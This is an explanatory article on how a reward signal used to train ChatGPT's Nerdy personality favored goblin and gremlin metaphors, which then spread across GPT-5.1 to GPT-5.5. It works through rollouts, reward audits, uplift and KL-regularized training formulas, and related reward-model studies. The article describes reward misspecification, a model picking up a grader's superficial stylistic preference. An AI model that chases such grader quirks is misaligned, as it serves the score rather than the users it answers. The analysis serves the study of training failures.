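# How the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality spread creature metaphors across GPT-5 models

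## What happened, and how are ChatGPT's personalities trained?

Between November 2025 and April 2026, the language models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often across successive versions, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traced the habit to the training of one optional ChatGPT style, the Nerdy personality. One of the scores that OpenAI used in that training tended to be higher for answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy style. By the time of the post, OpenAI had withdrawn the personality and removed the score. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a written instruction for its coding agent, Codex, to leave the creatures out.

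OpenAI gives the phrase "little goblin" as an example of the habit and calls it harmless or even charming when it appears once. A longer example appears on a help page where OpenAI shows sample replies in each of ChatGPT's styles. A user asks whether one could teach a raccoon to play with a tennis racket, and the best outcome in the Friendly reply is "a fuzzy chaos gremlin who enjoys smacking at balls for treats". Few readers would object to the gremlin here, because the question is silly and about an animal. The sample comes from Friendly, so it is not evidence about Nerdy. The same image becomes a verbal tic, a word or phrase that a model repeats with little need for it in context, when it keeps appearing in answers about tax forms or databases. A single reply can't show this repetition, so the evidence in this case consists mostly of counts.

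### What a user selects

A personality is a preset tone of voice that users choose in ChatGPT's settings, under "Personalization", from a menu labeled "Base style and tone". According to OpenAI, the choice affects how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. For example, two sample answers about how photosynthesis works describe the same biology in different tones. The Efficient one begins "Light energy converts carbon dioxide and water into glucose and oxygen", while the Quirky one calls photosynthesis "the quiet alchemy plants perform while pretending to be ordinary greenery".

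The preset is also not supposed to affect emails, résumés or code that a user asks ChatGPT to write. For these, ChatGPT should take the tone from the request. Someone who had chosen Nerdy and asked why a program crashed could expect a playful explanation followed by ordinary corrected code. Saved memories and custom instructions can further weaken a preset's effect.

Each personality in the menu relies on a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Nerdy's described an enthusiastic and playful mentor. The model processes these instructions along with whatever the user types. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-5.1 presets, Fidji Simo stressed that the model has the same capabilities whichever preset a user picks. The default personality also depends partly on a system prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list, under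 22 January 2026, a system prompt update that made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

### When Nerdy came and went

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality is three months older than GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, published on 7 August 2025, announced a research preview of four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. The release notes for the same day describe Nerd as playful and curious. When GPT-5.1 arrived on 12 November, OpenAI reworked the menu and listed Nerdy among the options "still available". The summary line of Emma Roth's report for The Verge, *OpenAI talks about not talking about goblins*, attributes the jump in goblins to the release of "GPT-5.1's 'Nerdy' personality", which would date the personality to November instead.

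Nerdy had been available since August, so its addition to the menu can't by itself explain the rise in November, when GPT-5.1 launched. Something else must have changed. OpenAI favors a change in training as the explanation, but it gives no date in its post for the first use of the Nerdy reward, and it acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

OpenAI also made two product changes in the same week of November. On 7 November, it began applying a user's chosen personality to all existing chats, where previously a new choice had affected only new chats. It also advertised GPT-5.1 as more reliable at following style preferences. Either change could have increased the amount of Nerdy-sounding text in ChatGPT's traffic, even with no change in training. Neither explains why that text would mention goblins in particular, and OpenAI has evidence beyond the November figures.

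OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset on 17 March 2026, twelve days after GPT-5.4 entered ChatGPT, and moved Nerdy users to the default personality. In the release notes, OpenAI said the change was meant to simplify the options and improve response quality, and did not mention goblins. Its April post lists the retirement first among its measures against the creature metaphors, but does not explicitly say that they were the reason for it. The two accounts are compatible, since repeated mentions of goblins make responses worse. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option.

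### Why train a style that a prompt can produce?

A paragraph of instructions can make a model sound nerdy, but OpenAI also used a reward. In his lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Nathan Lambert gives the usual reason for doing more than prompting, which is that prompting a personality gets "shockingly far" but the result is not stable. He describes a stronger method, which is to train the personality into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes.

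Lambert cites an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2025. They gave models a persona in different ways, told the models to break out of character, and used a classifier to judge which persona the resulting text still expressed. Personas set by a system prompt broke easily, while those trained into the weights persisted. In another demonstration, they trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to take on different narrow characters and asked each where to buy steroids. Every version declined, but the sarcastic one teased the user about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone.

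OpenAI had described a similar path for study mode, a tutoring setting. OpenAI said in its July 2025 release notes that study mode ran on custom system instructions and could behave inconsistently, and that it planned to train the behavior into its main models later. OpenAI's post confirms that the personalities had dedicated training but describes little of it. The post does establish that the Nerdy personality had its own reward, which applied when the Nerdy prompt was present.

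Lambert writes that this kind of training targets the words and phrases a model repeats and the larger behaviors they form, and that developers filter their data to remove stock openings such as "Certainly". So laboratories knew well before the goblins appeared that a model can overuse a word. Lambert adds that there was little public research on these methods as of mid-2026, so outsiders have little to compare OpenAI's account with.

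### From several answers to a changed model

Suppose a user asks why a program crashes, and the cause is a loop that reads past the end of a list. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to this question, called rollouts, rather than being given a correct answer to copy. Reward signals then score the rollouts. One signal might measure whether the diagnosis is right, and another whether the style suits the Nerdy prompt. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

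The table below shows one such step with invented numbers. It adds the two scores and compares each total with the average of the four totals, which is 1.0. This is a common and simple method, but OpenAI's post does not explain how the company combines its own signals.

| Rollout | Correctness | Nerdy style | Total | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The loop reads one item past the end of the list." | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
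| "A little goblin in your loop grabs one item past the end of the list." | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +0.7 |
| "The program cannot find its input file." | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| "Your input file has gone on holiday and left no note." | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both correct answers become more likely, but the goblin answer gains more, entirely because of 0.3 points for style. If correctness were the only signal, the first two rollouts would each score 1 against an average of 0.5 and would gain equally. A single step of this size changes almost nothing, but training repeats the step over a great many tasks, and a small advantage that consistently favors the same style adds up.

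In this simple scheme, the score applies to the whole answer. The 1.7 isn't divided among the joke, the diagnosis and the word "goblin", so the update makes all of them more likely. Over many tasks, the accidents largely cancel out. A word like "loop" gains little on balance because it appears in good and bad answers alike. But a word that appears mostly in the better-scoring answers keeps gaining, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. The designers of a style score may have wanted playfulness in general but rewarded one particular way of being playful.

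Rollouts can also be reused as training data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example answers and train it to reproduce them word for word. People write some of these examples, and models, including earlier ones, generate others. If someone picks the goblin answer as an example because its diagnosis is correct, the next round of training teaches the model the goblin as well as the diagnosis. Preference data consist of pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Developers use many such judgments either to train the model directly or to build a new reward. If the goblin answer is marked as better than the plain one, training on that pair would push the model or the new reward toward favoring goblins.

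OpenAI describes these steps as a feedback loop in which the reward makes the tic more frequent in rollouts, some rollouts become fine-tuning examples, and the model then produces the tic even more readily. OpenAI mentions preference data only as another route by which a tic could spread.

### One set of weights for every personality

Training uses several reward signals on the same model, and they don't all have to apply to the same tasks. A correctness score can apply to every programming question, but OpenAI used the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. If the crash question came without that prompt, the style column in the table would be empty and the first two answers would tie.

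However, the adjustments all go into one set of weights. Choosing Nerdy in the menu changed the text in front of the conversation, but didn't select a separately trained Nerdy model. If OpenAI had kept a separate model for each style, a mistake in the Nerdy reward could have reached the others only through reused data. In a shared model, a lesson is tied to the Nerdy setting mainly by the prompt, so the model has to learn that goblins go with that text and not with others. It may learn this well, badly or only in part.

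OpenAI also uses the same model for chat and coding. In April 2026, OpenAI's Romain Huet confirmed that there would be no separate GPT-5.5 model for coding, explaining that the company had merged Codex and the main model into a single system as of GPT-5.4 (quoted in Willison, 2026). After the merger, any change that training made to ChatGPT's style could also appear in a tool for writing software.

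### Dates

OpenAI's own pages give dates for all the main events except outsiders' discovery of the Codex instruction. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits a Twitter user called arb8020 with the message that drew attention to it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces a comment on the instruction by Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, time-stamped 06:14 UTC on 28 April. Willison (2026) quoted the line the same day. Outsiders had therefore noticed the instruction by the early morning of 28 April, within five days of the launch announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

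| Date | Event | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI introduces the personality, then called Nerd, together with GPT-5 | OpenAI, launch post |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 enters ChatGPT; Nerdy stays on the menu | OpenAI, release notes |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking enters ChatGPT | OpenAI, release notes |
| 17 March 2026 | OpenAI retires Nerdy | OpenAI, release notes |
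| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, launch post |
| 28 April 2026 at the latest | Outsiders find the creature instruction in Codex | Engadget; Willison |
| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation | OpenAI, post on the goblins |

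## How common were the goblins?

OpenAI first counted goblins after users complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

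OpenAI writes that the prevalence of goblins did not look especially alarming at the time, and it calls the finding a small quirk of vocabulary. Developers usually notice a faulty model when a test score falls or a training metric suddenly jumps, and the goblins caused neither.

OpenAI's text does not give the starting level for the 175% rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1, so the word may still have been rare. Hardly any user would have noticed a rise from 4 to 11 in every 100,000 answers, but nearly everyone would have noticed a rise from 4 to 11 in every 100. In one task from *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of sampling a language model's unusual behaviors, the model writes a book review, and the chance that "goblin" appears is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 9,000. That figure covers a single prompt and very short answers, so it is not an estimate for ChatGPT. But even a fortyfold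 rise from that level would put "goblin" in fewer than one answer in 200.

Individual users reported seeing them far more often than that. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported the word in over half of all conversations after the update to GPT-5.4. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene* quotes a Wall Street Journal report about Barron Roth, a product manager who counted more than 20 unprompted mentions. The number of answers Roth read is unknown. These reports may also overstate how common the goblins were, because people who see none are less likely to post about them.

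### Counting a word and counting a tic

A count of "goblin" includes answers to people who asked about goblins. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, propose two measures to keep frequency apart from need. Take *N* responses from one model, in one language and for one kind of task. Let *oᵢ* be 1 if the word occurs in response *i* and 0 if it does not. Response incidence is then

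*I* = (1/*N*) Σ *oᵢ*

which is simply the share of responses that contain the word. For the other measure, human raters read the responses. Let *Aᵢ* be 1 if they judge at least one occurrence in response *i* unnecessary or inappropriate, and 0 otherwise. Contextually unwarranted incidence is

*U* = (1/*N*) Σ *oᵢAᵢ*

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers mention a goblin. Five help someone plan a fantasy game, and the other 15 are about spreadsheets. Then *I* is 2% and *U* is 1.5%. A word can have a high *I* and a *U* near zero. For example, when OpenAI later searched its training data for other overused creatures, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

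OpenAI's published production figures show only how often the words appeared, so the share of unnecessary mentions has to be a rough guess. If users had about as much reason to hear about goblins after the launch of GPT-5.1 as before it, the whole increase was unnecessary. That amounts to 175 of every 275 mentions of "goblin" after the launch, or 64%, and 52 of every 152 mentions of "gremlin", or 34%. These are minimum figures, since some of the earlier mentions may have been unnecessary too.

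*U* would be harder to measure directly than the formula suggests. Users who pick a playful style have asked for playful language, so a rater would have to decide whether a goblin in a Nerdy answer counts as needless. Wu and colleagues recommend separating default prompting from explicit requests for a style, which would at least avoid combining the two cases in one number. Goblins also become annoying through repetition, which can be missed when each response is scored separately. To account for this, Wu and colleagues require repeated observations, across comparable contexts or within a long conversation, before they call anything a tic.

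Even *I* depends on choices about what to count. pants2 quotes three mentions from four messages: "legal goblins", "little goblins" and "the important goblin". A search for the exact word "goblin" would find only one. If two of the mentions came in the same message, the response incidence would be 2 in 4, while mentions per message would be 3 in 4. A longer answer also has more room for any given word, and Wu and colleagues ask researchers to report answer length and adjust for it.

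### Two thirds of the mentions from one preset

In March 2026, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and the company ran another analysis. This time it broke down ChatGPT's answers to real users by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".

The table below applies these shares to 100,000 responses. The total of 300 mentions is invented, but the ratios between the rows would be the same for any total.

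| | Responses | Goblin mentions | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 200 | 80 |
| Everything else | 97,500 | 100 | about 1 |
| All of ChatGPT | 100,000 | 300 | 3 |

Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 27 times as often as the average ChatGPT answer (0.667 / 0.025). That average includes the Nerdy answers, so it is better to compare them with all other answers, which mentioned goblins about a third as often as the average (0.333 / 0.975). Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest. Differences in length could account for part of this. If Nerdy answers were on average twice as long as the others, the ratio per word would still be about 39.

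A third of the goblin mentions still came from answers without the Nerdy personality. There were so many of those answers that even a very low rate produced many mentions.

The same percentages limit how common the word can have been, provided that OpenAI counted each response at most once. The rate was 78 times lower in other answers than in Nerdy ones, so even if every Nerdy answer mentioned goblins, only one in 78 of the others, or 1.3%, did. At that maximum rate, a user would need about 54 non-Nerdy answers to have an even chance of seeing the word. The true rate was presumably much lower, since it is hard to believe that every Nerdy answer mentioned goblins.

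This is hard to reconcile with goblins appearing in over half of one user's conversations. That user, pants2, may have chosen the Nerdy personality, though no one mentions this in the thread. The ceiling is also an average over all of ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 may have used the word more than the other models in use at the time.

Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, lists what OpenAI's account lacks, including absolute rates, confidence intervals and a breakdown by type of task. The missing confidence intervals probably matter least, because ChatGPT produces so many answers that chance alone could hardly explain why Nerdy, with a fortieth of the traffic, produced two thirds of the goblins. A breakdown by task would be more useful, because people who choose a nerdy style may ask more often about fantasy games, and some of Nerdy's goblins may have appeared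 because the user mentioned them first.

### Across model versions

OpenAI also published a chart of the prevalence of goblins and gremlins in production across models, using one-week averages, which smooth out daily variation. Prevalence falls during the life of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI attributes to retiring Nerdy in mid-March. It rises again with GPT-5.5, even without Nerdy.

Based on the shares in the table, goblin mentions across ChatGPT should have dropped by about two thirds if users who lost the Nerdy personality then saw goblins only as often as everyone else. The chart shows one model and both words, so it may not match this estimate exactly.

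The increase is also visible outside OpenAI. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* quotes a message from Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. Arena had plotted the use of words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" by successive GPT models and wrote of the phenomenon, "It's true." It added that its site had no instruction against gremlins. This is useful support because Arena's traffic is separate from ChatGPT's and OpenAI was not involved in the count.

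The LessWrong post's own experiments found few goblins. The post asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, what they would want to discuss if the conversation were about fantasy and adventure. Each model answered ten times without a system prompt, and goblins appeared in 2 of the 50 answers, one from GPT-5 and one from GPT-5.1. The post treats the results as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human feedback. But ten answers per model are too few to measure how often a rare word appears. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time.

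In another of the post's tests, models were asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in 8 of 10 tries, GPT-5.4 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none, which is nearly the reverse of the trend in production. A model's answer to this question apparently has little to do with the metaphors it uses in ordinary responses.

### Was it a fashion?

The Nerdy personality had 2.5% of ChatGPT's traffic but two thirds of the goblin mentions. OpenAI rejects a broad internet trend as the explanation because it would expect such a trend to spread more evenly. All of ChatGPT's personalities draw on the same training text, which includes internet posts where people call things goblins. If the word had become more common in that text, answers in every style should have used it at least somewhat more.

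The argument is weaker if the words are fashionable only in one style of speech. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on a language blog, traces "gremlin" and "goblin" to slang on the social network Tumblr, where users call themselves by these words, and from there to Reddit. The blogger suspects that a casual tone prompts the words and has never seen them in Codex, which the blogger always addresses in an authoritative voice. If that is right, the words would cluster in the playful presets even without a special reward for them.

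OpenAI compared how often GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins under each preset. The percentage changes in the table come from OpenAI's bar chart, as Jeremy Laird reported them for PC Gamer. Northeastern Global News (2026) gives the Nerdy figure as 3,881.4% and dates the comparison from December to March.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
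| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | decrease | below 1 |

The order of the rows fits Ace Linguist's explanation rather well, since goblin mentions grew more in the chattier presets and fell in the two businesslike ones. The size of Nerdy's increase is harder to explain this way. Quirky is also a playful style, but its rate grew about eightfold, compared with fortyfold for Nerdy. Tumblr slang may well explain why the models had these words ready to use, but it is years old, so a surge between two models released about three months apart would need some further cause.

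The same timing is evidence against the idea that Nerdy users just liked fantasy games more. Their tastes could explain a high rate, but not a 40-fold increase over one winter, unless those tastes changed drastically in that time.

Under GPT-5.4, Nerdy mentioned goblins 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT, after its rate had grown 39.8-fold since GPT-5.2. If the rate elsewhere grew 1.64-fold, as the Default personality's did, then under GPT-5.2 Nerdy mentioned goblins only about three times as often as the rest of ChatGPT (78 × 1.64 / 39.8). The two sets of figures may not cover the same traffic, so the earlier ratio could easily have been two or five, but either is far below 78. A playful system prompt could plausibly triple the use of a playful word. OpenAI began to suspect that the rest of the increase came from the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions.

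## Why did the Nerdy reward favor creature words?

The parts of the Nerdy system prompt that OpenAI has published do not mention goblins. They instruct the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who is enthusiastic about truth, philosophy and the scientific method. The model must also "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and handle weighty subjects without falling into "the trap of self-seriousness". The prompt describes the world as strange and adds that its strangeness "must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed".

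Two possible answers to the crash question show how a grader following these instructions could favor creature words. "The loop reads one item past the end of the list" is correct but not at all playful. "A little goblin in your loop grabs one item past the end of the list" gives the same diagnosis, but the word "goblin" satisfies several instructions by making light of a technical fault and treating it as something odd to be enjoyed. A goblin also fits into an answer about almost any problem, while a pun has to fit the words at hand and a joke about Gödel suits few questions.

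OpenAI does not explain what kind of grader produced the Nerdy reward. On frontpage, a mirror of the forum Hacker News, the user krackers reasoned that it was probably another language model, which would still leave unexplained why that model favored goblins. Another user, palmotea, guessed that the cause was a stereotype that nerds love fantasy, a genre that includes goblins. A grader that had picked up the stereotype from its training text might score a mention of goblins as nerdy as well as playful.

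Buzzwords make a speaker sound clever until everyone uses them, and nomilk suggested in the same thread that training for the best single answer may not penalize such overuse enough. The grader scores each answer separately, so a goblin in the fortieth answer can raise the score as much as a goblin in the first.

OpenAI researchers had described the general problem a month before the company's post. A reward model learns from human judgments to predict which answer people will prefer. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that it can also pick up "superficial stylistic preferences" that nobody intended. To find such preferences, they trained a language model to write grading guidelines in plain English. They gave it more reward when a second model, following those guidelines, more closely matched the reward model's choices.

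The guidelines derived for a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences favored a confident tone and concrete results, even when those results contained minor inaccuracies. In a separate test on web pages, a reward model preferred the page with the better layout although its buttons were broken. Applied to the Nerdy reward, Sodhi and colleagues' method might have produced a guideline about whimsical creatures. It could also have missed them, because it derives one set of guidelines for a whole domain, and adding a preference for one rare word would hardly improve how well the guidelines match the reward.

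### The audit

OpenAI suspected the personality training, so it used Codex to compare how the reward signals had scored rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and rollouts for the same task that contained neither.

The audit needed to compare answers within a single task because some tasks, such as a request for a bedtime story, tend to produce both goblins and high marks for playfulness. If it had pooled all tasks, answers with goblins would have scored well even under a grader that ignored the word.

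The difference between the groups is the uplift:

uplift = mean reward with the word − mean reward without it

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the crash question. Three mention a goblin and score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for Nerdy style, an average of 0.7. The other five score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, an average of 0.6. The uplift is 0.1, although two answers without a goblin scored higher than one with a goblin.

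A task can contribute to this comparison only if some of its answers contain the creature word and others don't. If a word appears in 1% of answers and the model writes 16 answers to each task, only about 15% of tasks will have even one answer with the word. This kind of audit therefore covers the tasks where the model tends to mention goblins, which may not be typical.

OpenAI says the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI does not define "dataset", but it presumably means a collection of training tasks.

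The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which goblin answers had a positive uplift. In the other 23.8%, the uplift was zero or negative. The figure doesn't measure how many answers mentioned goblins, how often a goblin answer beat its rivals, or how much higher goblin answers scored. It would be the same if the uplift in the positive datasets were 0.001 or 0.5. OpenAI writes that it gave creature metaphors "particularly high rewards", which suggests a sizable uplift, but it doesn't publish the size.

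Luck is not a very convincing explanation for the positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets. Suppose the reward ignored the words, so that its uplift was equally likely to be above or below zero in each dataset. The smallest number of datasets that can give 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive, and chance would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. With 32 positive out of 42, the probability falls below 0.1%. These figures assume that the datasets are independent. The more reward signals OpenAI examined, the more likely one was to stand out by accident, but the Nerdy reward was an obvious suspect before the audit began.

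### The word or the playfulness?

Positive uplift shows that answers mentioning goblins tended to score higher, but the mention itself may not have been the cause. Such answers are probably livelier in other ways too, with more jokes and warmer phrasing, and the grader may have rewarded that liveliness rather than the word.

One could distinguish the two possibilities by replacing the word "goblin" in an answer, changing nothing else, and scoring the answer again. The table gives invented scores for each possibility.

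| Answer | Score if the word itself earns something | Score if only playfulness does |
|---|---|---|
| "A little goblin in your loop grabs one item past the end of the list." | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "A little thief in your loop grabs one item past the end of the list." | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| "The loop reads one item past the end of the list." | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An audit that compares the top row with the bottom row finds a difference of 0.3 in both columns, so only the middle row distinguishes them. A careful test would try several substitutes, because "thief" might itself lower the score slightly. It would also insert goblins into answers that had none. The edited answers would need to read naturally, since awkward wording could also lower the score.

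OpenAI doesn't report such a check. It can conclude that its reward gave an advantage to answers with creature words. It also makes the stronger claim that it had rewarded creature metaphors, but something else in those answers may have raised their scores.

Training reinforces the whole answer, so the immediate effect on the model is nearly the same whether the reward favored creature words themselves or the playfulness they conveyed. The difference matters more for repairing the reward. A developer could subtract the points for creature words and keep the playful style only if those words earned points separately from playfulness.

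### How a small preference grows

A standard formula shows how far a small advantage can grow. Reinforcement learning often pursues two goals at once: a high average reward, and a model that stays close to the one that training started with. Formally, training looks for the policy π, meaning the model's probabilities for its possible answers, that maximizes

average reward − β × (divergence of π from π₀)

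Here π₀ is the original policy, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The divergence is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the known solution to this problem:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

In words, the trained model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is proportional to the original probability times an exponential function of the reward r. Adding a little probability to an answer raises the expected reward at a rate of r, and raises the penalty at a rate of β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer. At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be equal for all answers, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the result. Setting the differences equal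 and solving for π gives the formula.

Suppose β is 0.05 and every answer containing "goblin" scores 0.1 more than every other answer to the same prompt. Training then multiplies the odds that the word appears by exp(0.1/0.05) = e² ≈ 7.4. If the word appeared in 1% of answers before training, its odds rise from 1:99 to about 7.4:99, and it then appears in about 7% of answers.

| Uplift | β | Odds multiplied by | A 1% rate becomes |
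|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 55 | 36% |

Doubling the uplift squares the factor. While a word remains rare, a 40-fold rise requires an uplift of only about 3.7 times β, or 0.18 in this example. OpenAI publishes neither the uplift nor β, and does not confirm that it uses this penalty. The formula also describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop well before that. The table therefore can't be used to estimate what happened to GPT-5.4, but it does show that a grader with only a small preference for goblins can produce a model that mentions them far more often.

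The formula can also help show whether the reward favored the creature words themselves or only the playfulness of the answers that used them. If the reward gave every playful answer the same score and every plain answer a lower one, training would multiply the probability of each playful answer to a prompt by the same factor, so the share of playful answers that mention goblins would not change. If half of the Nerdy answers were already playful, making all of them playful could at most double the rate of goblin mentions. For playfulness alone to cause Nerdy's 40-fold rise, no more than about one in 40 Nerdy answers could have been playful under GPT-5.2, which is hard to believe because the preset's prompt demanded playfulness.

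So the simplest version of the marker explanation probably fails, but a subtler version could still be right. If the score rises with playfulness, and goblins appear mainly in the most playful answers, training would favor those answers most and could make goblins many times more common without any bonus for the word. The two models also differed in ways other than this reward.

Bhalla and colleagues then split a reward into separate terms, one for each concept that affects the score, including concepts that nobody meant to reward. Playfulness and creatures would each have a term that multiplies the odds. Their derivation assumes that the behaviors are statistically independent. Goblins and playfulness surely aren't independent, so the uplift alone can't give the size of each term.

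### Why goblins?

In the formula, the reward multiplies the original model's probability of mentioning a goblin. No reward could have raised that probability from zero, so ChatGPT must have had some chance of using the word beforehand.

ChatGPT was already using creature words before the Nerdy personality reached users in August 2025. Ace Linguist searched old ChatGPT conversations and found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o answer from 23 November 2024 and "goblin" in an answer from 27 March 2025. "Gremlin" appeared frequently through March and April. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and links to a Reddit thread about the names ChatGPT uses for people. The Nerdy reward is therefore much more likely to have amplified the habit than to have introduced it.

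One proposed origin was a blog post published on 6 September 2025, about two months before GPT-5.1. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, Willison (2025) nicknamed ChatGPT's search feature "Research Goblin" after it kept digging for facts about a restaurant built into a cliff in Exeter. Willison explained that a goblin is "very industrious, not quite human and not entirely trustworthy".

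After OpenAI published its explanation, a forum commenter suggested that this influential post had started the habit. When another user replied with OpenAI's account of the reward, the commenter reasonably objected that it did not explain why mentions had increased under Nerdy. The commenter withdrew the idea after learning that people had noticed goblins in April 2025, months before the post. The nickname therefore came too late to be the origin, though it may still have added a few mentions of goblins to later training text.

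The Tumblr and Reddit slang that Ace Linguist points to is old enough to be a possible source of the creature words. In 2024, OpenAI agreed a deal to train on Reddit content and reportedly made one for Tumblr data. Ace Linguist wonders whether this text entered GPT-4.5, released to some users in February 2025, but calls this a guess. GPT-4o had already used "gremlin" in November 2024, so GPT-4.5 can't have been the only source.

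People have also long used creatures to talk about machines. British pilots of the 1920s blamed gremlins for unexplained faults in their aircraft. A reply to *Goblin mode 24 hours later* quotes an early manual for the Unix operating system in which a gnome inside the computer collects what the user types. A model that explains software bugs can draw on plenty of such text. However, this tradition would favor "gremlin", and "goblin" grew faster after GPT-5.1. The tradition also doesn't account for raccoons and pigeons.

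Before OpenAI's post, several people guessed that human taste was responsible. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought that models trying too hard to write well overuse one or two tricks, and that a couple of the people rating answers "must have been really into" goblin imagery. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, hoped that the raters simply loved goblins. A commenter later declared Alexander right, but this is only partly justified because OpenAI blames a reward without saying whether human ratings shaped it.

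Under the formula, if goblins and, say, wizards earned the same uplift, training would leave the ratio between them unchanged. Goblins could come to dominate only by starting out more common or by earning more. Internet slang could have made them more common at the start, and the grader's training could have led it to score them higher. OpenAI has published evidence that the grader did score them higher but has not traced the cause.

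### "Delve" and other overused words

ChatGPT overused certain words long before the creature metaphors appeared. The best-known is "delve", which became much more common in scientific abstracts after the chatbot's release. In a 2024 study that Wu and colleagues review, Juzek and Ward identified 21 such words by tracking trends in published abstracts and comparing abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-3.5. Comparisons between models pointed to preference training as a plausible cause, but an exploratory study with human participants did not settle the mechanism.

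These findings concern an older model, GPT-3.5 from 2022, but they are still a useful comparison. Researchers studying "delve" could see the finished text but not the scores that had shaped ChatGPT, so they had to infer the role of training. OpenAI could compare the goblin rollouts with their rewards. Its audit is more direct evidence than anything in the older study, although outsiders can't repeat it.

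Newer experiments on open models show more clearly that models learn what their preference data favor. Bhalla and colleagues examined the preference data in Dolci, a public collection of training data. They used the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to break the answers down into features, such as a topic or a tone, and measured which features were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. When they trained the model on this data, those differences predicted which features would increase, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The training also increased the model's use of bold type, emojis, tables and em dashes.

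OpenAI's audit uses the same kind of comparison, so this result makes its inference more credible. The result does not show whether the word or the playfulness raised the reward, because a feature that merely accompanies the rewarded one will also be more common in the preferred answers.

In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues deliberately trained the same model to talk about goblins. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of the prompts in the fine-tuning data to feature goblins. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they made new pairs in which the preferred answer featured goblins and the rejected one was neutral. The resulting model discussed goblins in half of its answers on a suite of standard test tasks. Evidently, a preference expressed in a small part of the data can produce a very visible habit. But the researchers chose to reward goblins, whereas OpenAI's grader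 was meant to reward nerdiness.

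## Why did the habit appear outside Nerdy mode?

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from answers without that prompt. This is puzzling because the formula in the previous section changes the odds of an answer according to its reward for that particular prompt. Without the Nerdy prompt, answers that mentioned goblins received no extra reward, so their odds should not have changed. Older models already used creature words, which explains some of the mentions outside Nerdy mode but not an increase.

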